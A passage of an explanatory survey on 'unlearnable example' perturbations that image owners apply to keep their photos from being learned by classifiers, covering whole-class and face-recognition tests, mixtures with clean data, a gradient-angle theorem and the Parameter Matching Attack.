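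Autoregressive noise is better suited to a public standard because a trainer who knows the rule still does not know the random values that each image's noise starts from. But the JPEG compression that many websites apply to uploads would remove much of the noise.

### When the owner controls a whole class

An owner who controls all the images of one class does not need anyone else's cooperation. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2021 by adding LSP to every training image in one, three or five randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 reached these accuracies on clean test images:

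| Perturbed classes | Accuracy on perturbed classes | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 93.2% |

Error-minimising noise gave nearly the same results. The accuracies are below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the network learns to recognise perturbed classes by their patterns and so assigns clean test images, which have no pattern, to the unperturbed classes.

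In 2026, Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they perturbed only the bird images with PIL. The network classified images from the other classes accurately, but its predictions for birds were uncertain and almost random.

Face recognition is the most realistic application of this kind, because each person is a class and knows which photographs show their own face. In 2021, Yu and colleagues used LSP to perturb the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in the WebFace dataset, then trained an Inception-ResNet network to name the person in a photograph. On clean test photographs, the network correctly identified those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time.

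In 2021, Huang and colleagues reported about 16% for error-minimising noise in the same setting. They also needed photographs of 100 people from another dataset, CelebA, to compute their noise, whereas LSP needs no extra images.

The protection is incomplete because the network still did better than random guessing, which would be right about 0.01% of the time among 10,575 people. It also depends on perturbing all of a person's training photographs, including any that friends have posted. The network in this test could identify only people it had trained on, but many face recognition systems compare the features of two photographs. A network could learn good facial features from the other 10,525 people and then match one of the 50 using a single clean photograph.

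### When clean images remain in the class

A trainer usually has some clean images of a class, either collected before the owner began perturbing images or taken from other sources. In 2021, Yu and colleagues mixed clean and LSP-perturbed CIFAR-10 images and compared training on the whole mixture with training on its clean part alone. Liu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026.

| Share perturbed | 2021, clean part alone | 2021, mixture | 2026, clean part alone | 2026, mixture |
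|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 91.78% | 91.88% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 87.99% | 88.74% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 78.96% | 81.62% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 71.12% | 74.30% |
| 100% | – | 13.54% | – | 23.92% |

The perturbed images add little, but they do not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. In the 2026 tests, accuracy was 74.30% with 90% of the images perturbed and 23.92% with all of them perturbed. For each of the other seven poisons in that comparison, accuracy was at least 70% when 90% of the images were perturbed.

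At the higher shares, training on the mixture sometimes produced accuracy up to about three points higher than training on the clean part alone. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since a larger dataset means more weight updates per epoch. Liu and colleagues' results for PIL support this. With 60% of the images perturbed, the mixture reached 88.43% and the clean part alone 84.21%. When they repeated the clean images to keep the dataset at its original size, the clean part alone reached 88.56%.

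They also estimated that adding 45,000 PIL-perturbed images to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy no more than adding another 5,000 clean images would have.

This largely works for owners who want their own images to be worthless to the trainer, but not for those who want the trainer's model to fail. The model will probably recognise their cats too, because it has learned from pictures of other people's cats.

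The number of clean images probably matters more than their share. A tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images, but a tenth of a billion-image dataset is 100 million, enough to train a strong classifier. Tao and colleagues recommended adding clean data as a countermeasure, and in their 2021 tests on SVHN, accuracy rose as they added more.

Perturbing every new upload would lower the share of clean images only slowly. If a platform's collection grows by 20% a year and it perturbs every new photograph, the old clean ones will still make up more than a tenth of the total after 12 years, and their number will not have fallen.

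### Why the perturbed images do not interfere

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about a single training step. Let α be the share of perturbed images, $L_u$ the average loss on them and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean images. The trainer minimises

$$L=\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_c .$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. For a small step, the clean loss changes by its gradient times this movement:

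$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\Big[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\Big].$$

The theorem assumes that the two gradients are always at right angles during training, so that $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u=0$. What remains is

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2 .$$

The clean loss then falls as it would in training on the clean images alone, but with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\alpha$. With 90% of the images perturbed, each step makes a tenth of the progress, but an epoch has ten times as many steps, so the progress per epoch is about the same.

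The angle between the clean and perturbed gradients determines whether the perturbed images help or harm learning on clean data. Suppose a network has two weights, the clean gradient is (3, 4), the learning rate is 0.01 and 80% of the images are perturbed. If the perturbed gradient is also (3, 4), one training step lowers the clean loss by 0.25. If it is (4, −3), at right angles to the clean gradient, the loss falls by 0.05. If it is (−3, −4), the loss rises by 0.15.

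Liu and colleagues checked the assumption by training ResNet-18 on each poison and comparing the average gradients of clean batches with those of their perturbed copies. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

| Epoch | LSP | Autoregressive noise | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | PIL |
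|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.634 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 1.000 | −0.117 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.999 | 0.234 | 0.936 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.341 | 0.040 | 0.395 | 0.054 |
| 10 | −0.093 | −0.039 | −0.001 | −0.017 | −0.082 |

The gradients are nearly at right angles for every poison by the tenth epoch, but the assumption is clearly false early in training. For the first three epochs, images with autoregressive noise train the network almost exactly as clean images would, which fits the early peak in accuracy under that noise. Under LSP, the gradients diverge in the first epoch, and accuracy stayed low throughout the 2021 tests.

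The test also differs from the theorem's setting because Liu and colleagues measured gradients in networks trained only on perturbed images, while the theorem describes training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. A network that has learned from clean images could have quite different gradients.

The conclusion may hold even where the assumption does not, because the interference also depends on the size of the gradients. Once a network has learned to use the pattern, the perturbed images produce little gradient (gradient starvation), so the term $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u$ is small whatever the angle between the two gradients. An easily learned poison would therefore soon stop influencing the weights, and the clean images would determine the rest of the training.

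### An attack designed for mixtures

To harm a model that also trains on clean images, an owner needs perturbed images whose gradients oppose those of the clean images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposed an optimised attack for this purpose, the Parameter Matching Attack.

They first considered adding clean images to the usual two-level objective. They argue that the objective's two parts would then conflict, because the trainer's part lowers the loss on clean images while the owner's part raises it on images from the same distribution.

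Their alternative is to choose a bad model in advance and steer the trainer towards it. The owner needs some clean images to stand in for the trainer's unknown ones, and can set aside part of their own data for this. The attack then works as follows:

1. Give the images that the owner will perturb random wrong labels, and train a "destination" model on these together with the clean images.
2. Train a second model on the clean images and the perturbed images with their correct labels.
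3. As both models train, adjust the perturbations to bring the second model's weights closer to those of the destination model, while keeping every change within the budget.

If $\theta(\delta)$ stands for the weights of the second model and $\theta_{\text{des}}$ for those of the destination model, the owner looks for perturbations that solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(\theta(\delta),\,\theta_{\text{des}}\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

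where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. In effect, the correctly labelled images should change the network as mislabelled ones would.

Yu and Sakuma report that this lowered performance by more than 30% with only part of the data perturbed, and that none of the seven methods they compared it with did so. Their result conflicts with Liu and colleagues' claim that no existing method can substantially reduce accuracy in this setting. The 2025 attack that raises the Bayes error appears to be another exception.

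The Parameter Matching Attack lacks the practical advantages of a surrogate-free poison. The owner has to train two networks while optimising the noise and needs clean images that resemble the trainer's. The owner also has to hope that matching the weights of one surrogate will harm networks with other architectures.
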